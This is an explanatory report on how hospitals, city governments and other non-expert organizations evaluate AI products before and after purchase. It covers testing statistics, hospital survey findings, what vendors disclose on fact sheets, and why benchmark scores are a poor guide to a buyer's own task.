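# How non-expert organizations test AI systems before buying and deploying them

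## What a buyer needs to find out, and the arithmetic of testing

Hospitals, city governments, schools, police forces and ordinary firms buy artificial intelligence (AI) products that draft clinical notes, answer residents' questions, detect gunshots or screen job applicants. Few of them could build one. A buyer here means an organization that purchases an AI product and has no in-house machine-learning specialists who can assess it. The vendor is the company that sells the product, whether or not it built the underlying model.

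Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees who oversee technology purchases in seven US cities. Five of the cities had no capacity to develop AI in-house. Larger organizations can also lack expertise. GAO, the audit arm of the US Congress, reviewed 13 federal purchases in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), and officials at all five agencies it covered reported limited access to data scientists and engineers. A Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) team buying software to help assess benefit claims struggled to set the criteria for choosing a vendor.

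### Why AI is harder to check than ordinary software

A city that buys payroll software can check that it computes a given salary correctly, and the program will then give the same answer every time. Cities therefore review new software for security, ease of use and fit with existing systems. Johnson and colleagues found that cities seldom check whether the product does its job, because they assume that the vendor has programmed it correctly.

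An AI system can give different outputs for the same input. Language models generate text partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeating a prompt exactly at temperature zero, the least random setting, gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 9% for the open-weight model llama3.1-8b. Altering the prompts raised the figures to 57% and 27%. Much of this variation is harmless rewording, so changes in the score matter more. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), the later model GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements three times. The success rate stayed close to 96% across the three runs, but the number of valid test cases stayed the same for only 33 of the 43 requirements. A buyer who runs every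 case once can get a fair idea of the average and still be wrong about a particular case.

Performance also depends on local data and local users. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a model that assesses storm and flood damage to buildings from aerial images. Its officials told GAO that the model had difficulty distinguishing types of dwellings, and they expected accuracy problems on images from regions outside its training data. External validation, which means testing a finished system on data from a place or period its developer did not use, is meant to detect such problems. Even a good local result can become outdated. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, where the inputs change over time, from concept drift, where the right answer to a given input changes.

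The vendor, or the company behind the vendor's model, can also change the product after the sale. Buyers of ordinary software components get numbered versions that they can test before adopting. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that the provider of a hosted language model can alter the model, its safety rules or the systems around it while the customer keeps calling the same address. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine model providers and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model now in service is the one described in the safety documents. Five of the nine documented a way to pin a product to one fixed version. Some model names stay the same when the underlying model changes. DeepSeek, for example, has offered "deepseek-chat" continuously since May 2024 but has used several underlying models for it.

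*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows most clearly how much this matters for a test result. In its experiment, language models from several providers read a startup pitch and decided how much to invest, while the founder's name and university varied. A year after the first audit of four models, two had been withdrawn and a third was no longer available by the route the audit had used. The fourth was still available under its old name, but the extra money it gave to founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of the original amount. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes. The bias persisted throughout, so the first audit still identified its direction correctly but no longer its size.

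### Four questions

A buyer has four things to find out, and a good answer to one of them says little about the others.

*Does it work on our cases?* A buyer can find out by running an evaluation, which consists of a set of test cases and a rule for scoring the system's outputs. The cases have to come from the buyer's own work or something very close to it. A benchmark, which is a fixed evaluation reused to score many systems, usually contains somebody else's cases.

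A buyer needs to find out whether a product helps its staff, because a product can score well in tests and still add nothing. The VA developed a system called SoKat to find signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses, and retired it in January 2023 before it entered production. Officials told GAO that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. They could not have judged this from SoKat's accuracy alone, without comparing it with what the department already had. The strongest comparison is a randomised trial, which gives the product to randomly chosen users or sites and compares them with the rest.

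*Whom does it harm when it fails?* A transcription product that garbles 2% of consultations might fail equally often for all patients, or mostly for those with one accent. The buyer therefore needs error rates broken down by group. Some of the city employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed had asked vendors for these rates, and the vendors refused. The kind of error also matters, because a simple tally counts a wrong drug dose the same as a misspelled street name.

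*Will it stay that way?* A buyer can find out only by testing repeatedly. The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) advised departments to plan for testing over a system's whole life.

### What a buyer can test at each stage of a purchase

Public bodies follow the most formal buying process. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), provides a detailed template for it. The memo binds only US federal agencies, but its testing rules contain nothing specific to them.

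The process starts with a market search. At this stage, OMB advises agencies to seek demonstrations in conditions close to real use, including on the agency's own network. A buyer can also set up a sandbox, a closed environment where a trial product can do no damage. Chile's digital agency built one to check vendors' claims before full deployment, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*. This is also the easiest time to collect test cases and measure how well staff do the job unaided, because no vendor's product has yet shaped anyone's idea of success.

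The buyer next writes a request for bids, often called a request for proposals. This document largely determines what the buyer can test later. Open Contracting Partnership's *Key questions to ask* suggests deciding by this stage what "good enough" performance means for the task and how to measure it. A buyer who waits until the bids arrive will tend to adopt whichever measure the vendors chose.

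Buyers then score the bids. In one city that Johnson and colleagues describe, ten employees scored each bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to pick three vendors for a live demonstration. Such scores are based on what the vendor has written. OMB tells agencies to test the proposed products themselves before selection, as far as practicable. The vendor normally picks the examples for a demonstration, but a buyer learns much more by bringing its own cases, with the correct answers already written down.

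A pilot is a limited period of real use, meant to inform a decision to buy or expand. It is the earliest stage at which a buyer can learn whether the product helps staff, provided someone has recorded how they worked before the pilot. Officials running Maven, a US defense program that analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, told GAO that they awarded relatively small contracts to several vendors to test their products before committing to larger contracts. This arrangement avoids the problem faced by the cities in the interview study, which had to negotiate and sign a contract before they could use a product behind a vendor's paywall. Some city employees regretted the terms once harms appeared.

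Whether a buyer can keep testing after the award depends on the contract. OMB requires terms that let the agency evaluate the product regularly, for instance every quarter, with the vendor providing access and time. The agency must use data it has defined itself for its independent evaluations, and the vendor should not be able to see that data. OMB also encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one falls short. To meet a deadline, FEMA used an existing contract that lacked such terms to buy a tool for drafting disaster plans, and found that it could not require the vendor to do any testing after the award.

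Rollout exposes the product to the full range of cases and users, including people who never volunteered for the pilot, so the buyer should rerun its tests as use spreads. Monitoring then means repeating the tests on a schedule and after every announced change. OMB advises setting criteria in advance for ending use, which spares the buyer from arguing about what performance is unacceptable once the money is spent.

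Many purchases skip most of these steps. Staff buy cheap subscriptions on a purchasing card, accept free tools, or join a contract that another government has negotiated. Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* (2025) identifies another route, AI features that arrive inside software an agency already uses. Buyers may only be able to test such products after they are in service.

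### How much a handful of cases can prove

A buyer who gets a performance figure from a vendor still has to interpret it. A privacy specialist in one of the seven cities, whose department did ask for such figures, said, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" A few calculations help a lot with this question.

Suppose a product gets 90 of 100 test cases right. Another 100 cases from the same source might give 87 or 94. A 95% confidence interval expresses this chance variation as a range, computed by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test. For a share p measured on n cases, the range runs roughly from p − 2√(p(1−p)/n) to p + 2√(p(1−p)/n), which here is 84% to 96%. With 900 right out of 1,000, it narrows to between 88% and 92%. Halving the width takes four times as many cases. A rival product that gets 86 of 100 right has a range of about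 79% to 93%, and the four-point gap is weak evidence that the rival is worse. Running both products on the same cases can make the comparison more precise.

The formula doesn't work when a test finds no failures, because it then gives a range of zero width. An upper limit on the failure rate can still be calculated. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n at 95% confidence. A product with 0 failures in 60 cases could therefore still fail 5% of the time, which would mean 500 faulty notes a year in a hospital that records 10,000 consultations annually. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 cases without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000.

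The same rule shows why harm to a small group is easy to miss. If a system passes all 600 test cases, the upper limit on its overall failure rate is 0.5%. If only 30 of those cases involve speakers of a particular language, the upper limit for them is 10%.

Both calculations assume that the cases are independent and drawn from the mix the product will handle in use. Sixty questions about one patient are closer to one case than to sixty, and running a single case sixty times measures only how much the output varies. If the vendor picked the cases, neither calculation applies to the buyer's own cases.

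### Why a good detector can be wrong in most of its alarms

When a product looks for something rare, such as a weapon in a bag or an early sign of sepsis, the buyer also needs to calculate what share of its alarms will be correct. For example, a detector might catch 90% of true cases and wrongly flag 5% of the others. If one person in 1,000 is a true case, then among 100,000 people it will catch 90 of the 100 true cases and raise 4,995 false alarms among the other 99,900. Of the 5,085 alarms in total, 90 are correct, or about 1.8%.

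The detector is the same in every row below, and only the base rate changes. The base rate is how common the thing being detected is among the people or items checked.

| Base rate | Correct alarms per 100,000 | False alarms per 100,000 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

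A vendor who tests a detector on a collection in which half the items are positive can truthfully report that 95% of its alarms are right, but a buyer with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 will find that fewer than 2% are. The share of alarms that are right is called precision, and the share of true cases caught is called recall. Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* warns that non-experts sometimes confuse precision with accuracy, which is the share of all verdicts that are correct. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, this detector is 95% accurate, while a device that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

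At that base rate, half the alarms would be right only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about 0.09% of negative cases. By the 3/n rule, a buyer would need to test about 3,300 negative cases without a false alarm to confirm a rate that low. Whether 1.8% is acceptable depends on what an alarm leads to, since an unnecessary armed police response can do far more harm than an unnecessary second look at a scan.

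### The area under the curve

Vendors of detection products often quote a single figure, the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, or AUC. Most detectors give each case a score and raise an alarm when the score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also produces more false alarms. The ROC curve plots that trade-off across every possible threshold, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without the condition. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

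Say two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one, and the sick patient scores higher in five of them, so the area is 5/6, or 0.83. With the threshold at 0.7, the detector catches one of the two sick patients and raises no false alarms. At 0.35, it catches both but also flags one healthy patient. The area is 0.83 at either threshold, so a buyer can't use it to determine which of these two versions they will get.

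The area under the curve (AUC) also does not depend on the base rate. If the scores of true cases and of the others each follow a bell curve of the same width, the detector in the table has an AUC of about 0.98. That looks excellent, but at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, 98 of every 100 alarms are still false. A buyer who receives an AUC has to ask the vendor which threshold the product will use, and what its recall and false-alarm rate are at that threshold. The buyer can then combine those two rates with its own base rate to estimate the alarms its staff will have to answer.

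## What buyers say they do: surveys and interviews

In 2023 the American Hospital Association, a trade group, began asking hospitals whether they test their predictive models on their own patients' data. These models estimate, for example, a patient's risk of developing sepsis or chance of missing an appointment. The questions are part of the association's yearly IT survey, which the federal government's health technology office funds.

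According to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), the AHA sends the survey to the chief executive of every US hospital and asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's IT, typically the chief information officer, complete it. Among acute care hospitals outside the federal system, 58% responded in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Hospitals that did not respond were more often small, rural and independent, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). Analysts therefore give extra weight to the small, rural and independent hospitals that did respond. Weighting can't correct for everything, since hospitals with some testing to report may have been more willing to respond.

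The survey asks what share of a hospital's models have been "evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". It asks separately about accuracy and bias, and its example of a bias check is whether false alarms are equally common among patients of different races. In 2024 it also began asking about evaluation or monitoring after a model goes into use. The answer options are all, most, some, few, none and "don't know".

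In the table below, the figures for "all or most" models come from Huang and colleagues and those for "at least a few" from Chang and colleagues. Both sets of figures cover only hospitals that use predictive models.

| Check on local data | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least a few models, 2023 | At least a few models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% | 80% | 82% |
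| Bias | 45% | 56.9% | 73% | 74% |
| Monitoring after deployment | not asked | 58.1% | not asked | 79% |

The share of hospitals that tested at least a few models hardly changed. Most of the improvement seems to have come from hospitals that already tested some of their models and began testing more of them.

In 2024, 15% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had tested any models for accuracy, 21% didn't know whether it had tested any for bias, and 18% didn't know whether it had monitored any. If Chang and colleagues kept these hospitals in the total, as they appear to have done, only about 3% of hospitals said they had tested no models for accuracy. Respondents' uncertainty is less surprising given who is accountable for evaluation. Two thirds of hospitals named a dedicated AI committee and 60% named department heads, but only 41% named IT staff.

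### Why the published figures differ

*New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports figures of 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias from an earlier analysis of the 2023 answers, led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota. All three analyses used the same survey, but Huang and colleagues linked the answers to a second AHA survey, dropped hospitals with missing data and calculated their own weights. Choices like these can be expected to produce differences of one or two percentage points.

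Analyses of the same answers can differ by more than this. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the 2024 answers and found that 65.6% of hospitals had tested all or most models for accuracy, 52.9% had tested them for bias and 53.3% monitored them. Each figure is about four or five points lower than in the table. Everson and colleagues counted 1,752 hospitals as users of predictive models, including some whose models were not built into the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' files. Chang and colleagues counted 1,587. Comparing Nong's 61% for 2023 with Everson's 65.6% for 2024 would show only about half the improvement found by either analysis that used the same method for both years.

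The result depends even more on how many models a hospital must test to be counted than on which hospitals are included. The headline of Tradeoffs' *Lots of Hospitals Using AI, Few Testing for Bias* (2025) is based on the 44% figure, which appears to count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models. In Chang and colleagues' analysis, another 29% had tested some or a few. It would be fairer to say that most hospitals tested at least a few models for bias in 2023, but fewer than half tested all or most of them.

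### Which hospitals test least

Independent hospitals reported the least testing of any group Chang and colleagues examined. The next table shows the share of hospitals in each group that checked all or most of their models in 2024. A critical access hospital has fewer than 25 beds and is at least 35 miles from the next hospital.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
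| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| State or local government | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Uses the market-leading EHR vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another EHR vendor | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Accuracy testing also did not increase at independent hospitals, where the rate was 44% in 2023 and 41% in 2024. At hospitals in larger systems, it rose from 66% to 76%.

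Part of the gap may come from the question's wording, which allows data from the "hospital or health system". A small hospital that belongs to a chain can answer yes if the chain tested the model on patients at another site, while an independent hospital has to do the testing itself. Central testing may also help explain why for-profit hospitals reported nearly the same high figure for all three checks. Testing at another site provides evidence about the product, but it doesn't establish that the model works on the small hospital's own patients.

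Independent hospitals are also less likely to use these products. In 2024, 37% had predictive models in their EHR, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger systems. Nong told Tradeoffs that hospitals with few resources have two bad choices: use tools they can't validate, or avoid AI and miss whatever benefit it offers.

The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists several reasons Nong's team suggested for why hospitals skip testing. Testing costs money and takes technical skill, and hospitals have no financial incentive to do it. Some may underestimate the possible harm or think nobody requires them to test. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, hospitals that built some of their own models were more likely to test, probably because building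 and testing take similar expertise. A hospital that buys all its models lacks that advantage. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from their EHR vendor.

In the 2023 data, hospitals that used models to predict inpatient risks were also more likely to report local testing than those that used them for billing or outpatient follow-up. Nong's team suspected that hospitals wrongly regard administrative products as low-risk. Those products spread fastest over the following year. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61%, and the share using it for scheduling from 51% to 67%.

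The Association of Health Care Journalists describes a scheduling tool that clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco examined. The tool predicted who would miss an appointment from characteristics such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, then booked a second patient into the same slot. If both patients came, each got less time with the clinician. An accuracy test alone would not have revealed this problem, because the tool could predict absences correctly and still give some groups of patients shorter appointments. The hospital decided to offer likely absentees flexible times, video appointments and help with transport instead of double-booking them.

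### Generative AI and the missing figures on testing

Hospitals have since adopted generative AI, which produces new content such as text. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed the AHA's 2025 survey, which had a response rate of 55%, and found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI and 77% used generative AI. The most common use was the AI scribe, which listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. Some 73% of hospitals had one.

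Counting only generative AI built into the EHR, the share nearly doubled in a year, from the 31.5% that Everson and colleagues reported for 2024 to 61% in 2025. The 77% total for 2025 isn't directly comparable with the 2024 figure because it also includes separate tools, which the AHA didn't ask about in 2024.

None of these analyses gives the share of hospitals that test their generative AI products. The 2024 questions on evaluation covered only "machine learning or other predictive models". For 2025, Richwine and colleagues report what hospitals use generative AI for and who supplies it, but not how many test it.

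The figures for predictive models are a poor guide to how hospitals test AI scribes. A hospital can check a sepsis model by comparing its alarms with the diagnoses that doctors later recorded. To check a scribe, someone has to compare its draft with what the doctor and patient said. A hospital with a well-established procedure for checking predictive models may have none for checking scribes.

Everson and colleagues examined whether hospitals that tested their predictive models carefully were also quick to adopt generative AI. They compared hospitals that already used it in 2024 with those that planned to start within a year. Hospitals that ran all three checks on most or all of their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to be current users than hospitals that ran only one, after adjustment for size, ownership, EHR vendor and other characteristics. Hospitals that ran none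 of the checks were also less likely to be current users. Everson and colleagues suggest that the thorough testers have the skills to adopt the technology but want more evidence first. The data cover only one year and can't confirm that motive, but they do suggest that the first hospitals to buy generative AI were generally not the ones best prepared to test it.

### What a hospital's "yes" can mean

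One person answers for the whole hospital, and often for many products. In 2025, hospitals with any AI reported an average of nine of the 16 listed uses. Huang and colleagues warn that respondents may misremember, interpret the terms differently or give the answer that makes their hospital look good.

The survey also doesn't define "evaluated". It has no questions about how many patients the test covered, who ran it, what error rate the hospital considered acceptable or whether the hospital ever rejected a model. A hospital that once checked a sepsis model against 50 patients' records can give the same answer about accuracy as one that repeats a large test every quarter, or one whose vendor ran the analysis and sent a report. Some respondents may even count a vendor's report on other hospitals' patients, although the question refers to local data. The 70.7% figure for accuracy therefore probably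 overstates how many hospitals have rigorously tested most of their models, although some hospitals that answered "don't know" may also have done so.

Before the national data existed, Nong interviewed staff at 13 academic medical centers, which are among the best-resourced hospitals in the country. Their processes ranged from a standing committee that reviewed every AI tool to a single person who decided which tools to use. Only four of the 13 described any consideration of fairness between groups of patients. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) welcomes the fact that most hospitals evaluate their tools but also notes that the depth of evaluation varies.

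### How AI reaches city staff without a review

This body of research includes no comparable national survey of city governments, so the evidence on them comes from interviews. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 city employees for 60 to 90 minutes each between December 2023 and June 2024. They started with professional contacts in four cities, who introduced them to others. Seven of the eight cities they invited took part. Most interviewees worked in IT or innovation departments. The sample leans toward large cities, and Johnson and colleagues caution that most local governments probably work differently. Employees in the smaller cities knew less about the available guidance and felt further behind, so a more typical sample might well have shown less testing.

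Staff may buy products below a set price at their own discretion, so cheap and free products can skip review. A procurement director explained that these price limits are meant to sort projects by risk. But price is a poor measure of risk for AI, because a product that costs almost nothing can handle sensitive information or influence important decisions. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. In another city, an employee used a free transcription tool that collected people's data without proper consent and could have exposed residents' information to the vendor.

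The cities differed in how much oversight they had of purchases. An IT director in one city said that purchases below a limit in the tens of thousands of dollars got little oversight, and that the IT department often learned of them only afterwards. The police and schools there did not have to consult IT at all. Another city centrally reviewed everything that involved a vendor, including donations.

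Several employees also struggled to turn off AI features that vendors had added to software their cities already used. One city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI outside the formal bidding process, though they relied on employees' accounts and did not count purchases. If they are right, a reform that adds testing requirements only to requests for bids would miss much of the AI that cities acquire.

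Three of the seven cities had responded by setting up a separate AI review, run by IT staff, which could also cover free and cheap products. The review's effect depended on who had the final say. In one city where the review was compulsory, an IT director refused to buy a product after the vendor said that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". In some other cities, reviewers could not stop a purchase, and many products went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

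### What city staff could and could not ask

Vendors did not volunteer basic information, so staff had to know what to ask, and employees in cities without AI standards were often unsure. One team bought a chatbot without considering that it might hallucinate, or state as fact something the source material does not contain. A participant said inaccuracy never came up in the conversation with the vendor. Sales demonstrations strongly influenced what staff believed a product could do.

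Some cities had begun to send vendors a list of questions from the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments, about what data they trained the system on, how they tested it and how well it performed. Vendors often declined to answer, citing intellectual property. They also refused to say whether they would train their models on the city's data. Other vendors were more open. One that sold autonomous drones disclosed the conditions in which its system was inaccurate, and the city changed its rules to keep the drones from being used in those conditions.

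Vendors' answers did not always help city employees judge a product. Several employees wanted clear thresholds for acceptable performance, but the available guidance left that decision to each city. Vendors also measured performance on their own private data, so staff could not compare figures across products. Some interviewees wanted an outside body to vet products for them.

These difficulties predate the rush to buy generative AI. For *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges* (2023), Autio, Cummings and colleagues interviewed 11 US state and federal officials in early 2022, then discussed a draft with 25 more in workshops. They concluded that government purchasing rarely took performance and evaluation into account. Google Cloud, which sells AI to governments, funded the work, and most interviewees already knew the technology well. Johnson and colleagues also cite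 earlier research that found gaps in what public buyers in Kenya and Uganda knew about AI's risks.

The hospital survey gives a more favorable picture than the city interviews. Their methods differ, but hospitals probably also find it easier to check whether a model works. A hospital that buys a model to predict readmissions can compare the predictions with its later records of who was readmitted, while a city that buys a chatbot has no such record unless somebody creates one.

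Cities disagreed most about who should be responsible for testing after deployment. Vendors often supplied no performance results once a product was in use. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system was still effective, but the vendor didn't share evaluations or explain how to do one, so the staff devised their own measures. A chief information officer in another city preferred to test independently, because a vendor could report selectively and because the work taught the city's staff about AI. Four of the 19 interviewees described evaluations run by their own cities. Seven thought vendors should be responsible for monitoring and audits, though some employees pointed out that vendors have little incentive to report unfavorable results.

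## What vendors disclose: fact sheets and benchmark scores

City staff said in the interviews that vendors often declined to answer the GovAI Coalition's questions. Other vendors have answered them on a form called the AI FactSheet. Their answers show fairly directly what companies will tell a public buyer about how well a product works.

### What vendors wrote on the FactSheet

The FactSheet has 23 open questions on topics such as the product's purpose, training data, performance and oversight, and more than 300 public bodies have used it. US state and local governments founded the coalition in 2023. A vendor has to complete a FactSheet to join, and the coalition keeps a searchable public registry of completed sheets. Its reviewers mainly check that a sheet is complete, so each government has to judge the quality of the answers itself.

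In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 fact sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025 and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the sheets separately on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, then settled their disagreements. A sheet got 1 on a topic if it contained little or no relevant information, 2 if the information was general, and 3 if it was specific.

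Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 sheets getting the top score. On evaluation, 22 sheets got the lowest score. Vendors reported no performance results on 21 sheets. On 18 of those, they named a measure, such as word error rate (roughly, the share of words a transcript gets wrong), but gave no number. No vendor answered the performance questions fully enough to score a 3. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so a buyer could not repeat a vendor's test or run a rival product on the same cases.

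Answers about training data were no better, and 22 sheets again got the lowest score. One vendor wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images" but did not say what they showed.

This kind of scoring involves judgment, and the scale was not designed for this form, but it takes little judgment to see that a sheet contains no performance figure. The sample probably makes the industry look more open than it is, because these vendors chose to join an initiative that promotes disclosure.

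### What a single accuracy figure leaves out

One vendor did give a number, "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A buyer can do very little with it.

The vendor did not describe the test cases. Its own staff may have made up tidy questions, in which case the product could do much worse on residents' misspelled questions about a real city's rules. If there were 50 cases, the score would also be imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 82% to 98%, even if the cases perfectly matched the buyer's.

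The buyer also doesn't know who scored the answers or what counted as correct. If a chatbot gives the right fee for a building permit but leaves out the deadline, a developer might mark the answer correct and a permit officer might mark it wrong. The scorer might also have excluded questions the chatbot declined to answer, which would raise the percentage.

Finally, the vendor did not compare its product with any alternative. A score of 90% is a step backwards if the city's staff answer the same questions correctly 98% of the time, but it could be a large improvement if residents now rely on a search page that finds the right answer 60% of the time.

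Another chatbot vendor wrote that it measures "precision", meaning that answers are correct and match the question, and reported a current level of 79.5% against a target of 90%. Precision means something different for a detector, so a buyer who compared this figure with another company's "precision" could be comparing two different things. The buyer could learn from the sheet what counted as a good answer and that the product had missed the vendor's own target, but the sheet didn't describe the test. Kuehnert and colleagues use it as an example of a score of 2.

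Several vendors answered the question about performance with business results, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". Buyers need to know about time savings too, but those figures don't measure whether the reports are accurate.

### Why vendors say so little

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they worried about competitors. Anything a company sends to a US government agency may become public under open-records laws, which especially worried small firms without legal staff. One vendor would not describe its methods on its fact sheet because "that's our edge". Many vendors also build on another company's model and can't see how that company trained it.

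Vendors have another reason to write sales copy, since their sheet in the registry may be the first thing a potential customer reads. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Some officials were happy with sheets written this way. A finance specialist in a small city said they only wanted to know how the AI solves the problem, not the technical details of how it works.

These reasons better explain why vendors omit details about training data than why they omit performance results. A vendor that builds on an OpenAI model may not know what OpenAI trained it on, but it can still test its own product on 200 permit questions and report the result without revealing its prompts or methods. A simpler explanation for the missing results is that an honest 79.5% looks bad in a public registry beside a rival's claim of "high accuracy", and nobody penalizes the rival for being vague.

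Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the FactSheet is still worth using to start a conversation with vendors. Buyers can learn from a vague answer what to ask next. For example, one vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", so a city could ask what the reviewers do. A city privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the city not to use those answers against it.

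This is plausible, but the evidence comes from interviews, mostly with people active in the coalition. The study did not measure whether cities that used the form got better evidence or made better purchases. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to base its quality certification on the sheets alone, and they recommend that governments combine them with independent audits, sandbox pilots or tests of the system. Agencies now often rely on security certificates, which don't cover the accuracy of a product's output.

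### Public claims about AI scribes

Doctors looking for an AI scribe have a similar problem with regulatory claims. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* searched the web, procurement portals and official registers in November 2025 and identified 118 products marketed as AI scribes, 15 of them unavailable to UK users. It recorded what each vendor claimed about medical device rules and data protection, and looked for supporting evidence.

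According to National Health Service (NHS) guidance, many scribes may legally count as medical devices, but the vendors of only nine products explicitly claimed Class I status, the lowest-risk category. The researchers definitively found six of the nine on the regulator's register, under the same company or a clearly linked one. Data-protection statements were far more common, covering 88 products, but vendors rarely published supporting evidence, such as a written assessment of the risks to patients' data. The counts are slightly uncertain because the review's breakdown of how clinicians could access the products adds up to 121 rather than 118.

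A vendor that makes no claim has not necessarily broken a rule, since some of these products may fall outside the definition of a medical device. Clinicians had to contact the vendor or book a demonstration to get access to 51 of the products, and some of those vendors may share documents with serious buyers. Still, the review shows that a practice comparing scribes online could seldom confirm what it read. The review did not cover the accuracy of the notes, though some vendors have published their own studies of errors.

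### Why a benchmark score is a poor guide to a buyer's task

Companies that develop the underlying models publish many more numbers. They usually announce a new model with its scores on well-known benchmarks, and a vendor whose product runs on that model can quote those scores without having tested the product.

A model may score well on a benchmark because it has memorized the answers. Developers train language models on text from the internet, which can include a benchmark's questions and answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks, which makes it more likely that models have already seen the questions. Some developers also train their models specifically for popular tests. Both can raise a model's score without making it better at a buyer's own task, such as answering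 questions about one council's parking permits.

Outsiders usually can't tell how much a leak has raised a score, but they can test the model on newer material. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested models on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that is nearly a decade old, and on its 2026 sequel. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the hardest level of the original and 35% at the hardest level of the sequel, which is easier. The models know less about the sequel, so the good results suggest that they did not rely only on prior knowledge of the original. A possible leak is therefore a reason to doubt a score, but the score may still be sound.

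Companies can also choose which results to publish. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of users, who compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, a lead that should win a model about 64% of votes against its rival. The researchers also submitted models to the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage even by submitting identical copies of one model.

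Identical models can get different scores by luck, so a vendor that publishes only its best result is likely to overstate its model's accuracy. Suppose a vendor tests ten versions of a chatbot, each on a fresh set of 100 questions, and every version would answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run. The best of the ten will score about 86% on average. A buyer who sees only the 86% can't tell that a typical result was 80%, but can ask how many versions the vendor tested and how it chose which result to report.

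A benchmark may also lack what researchers call construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what its name suggests. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle the larger numbers on which language models struggle. Other benchmarks require a strict answer format, so a model can lose points for formatting even when its answer is correct.

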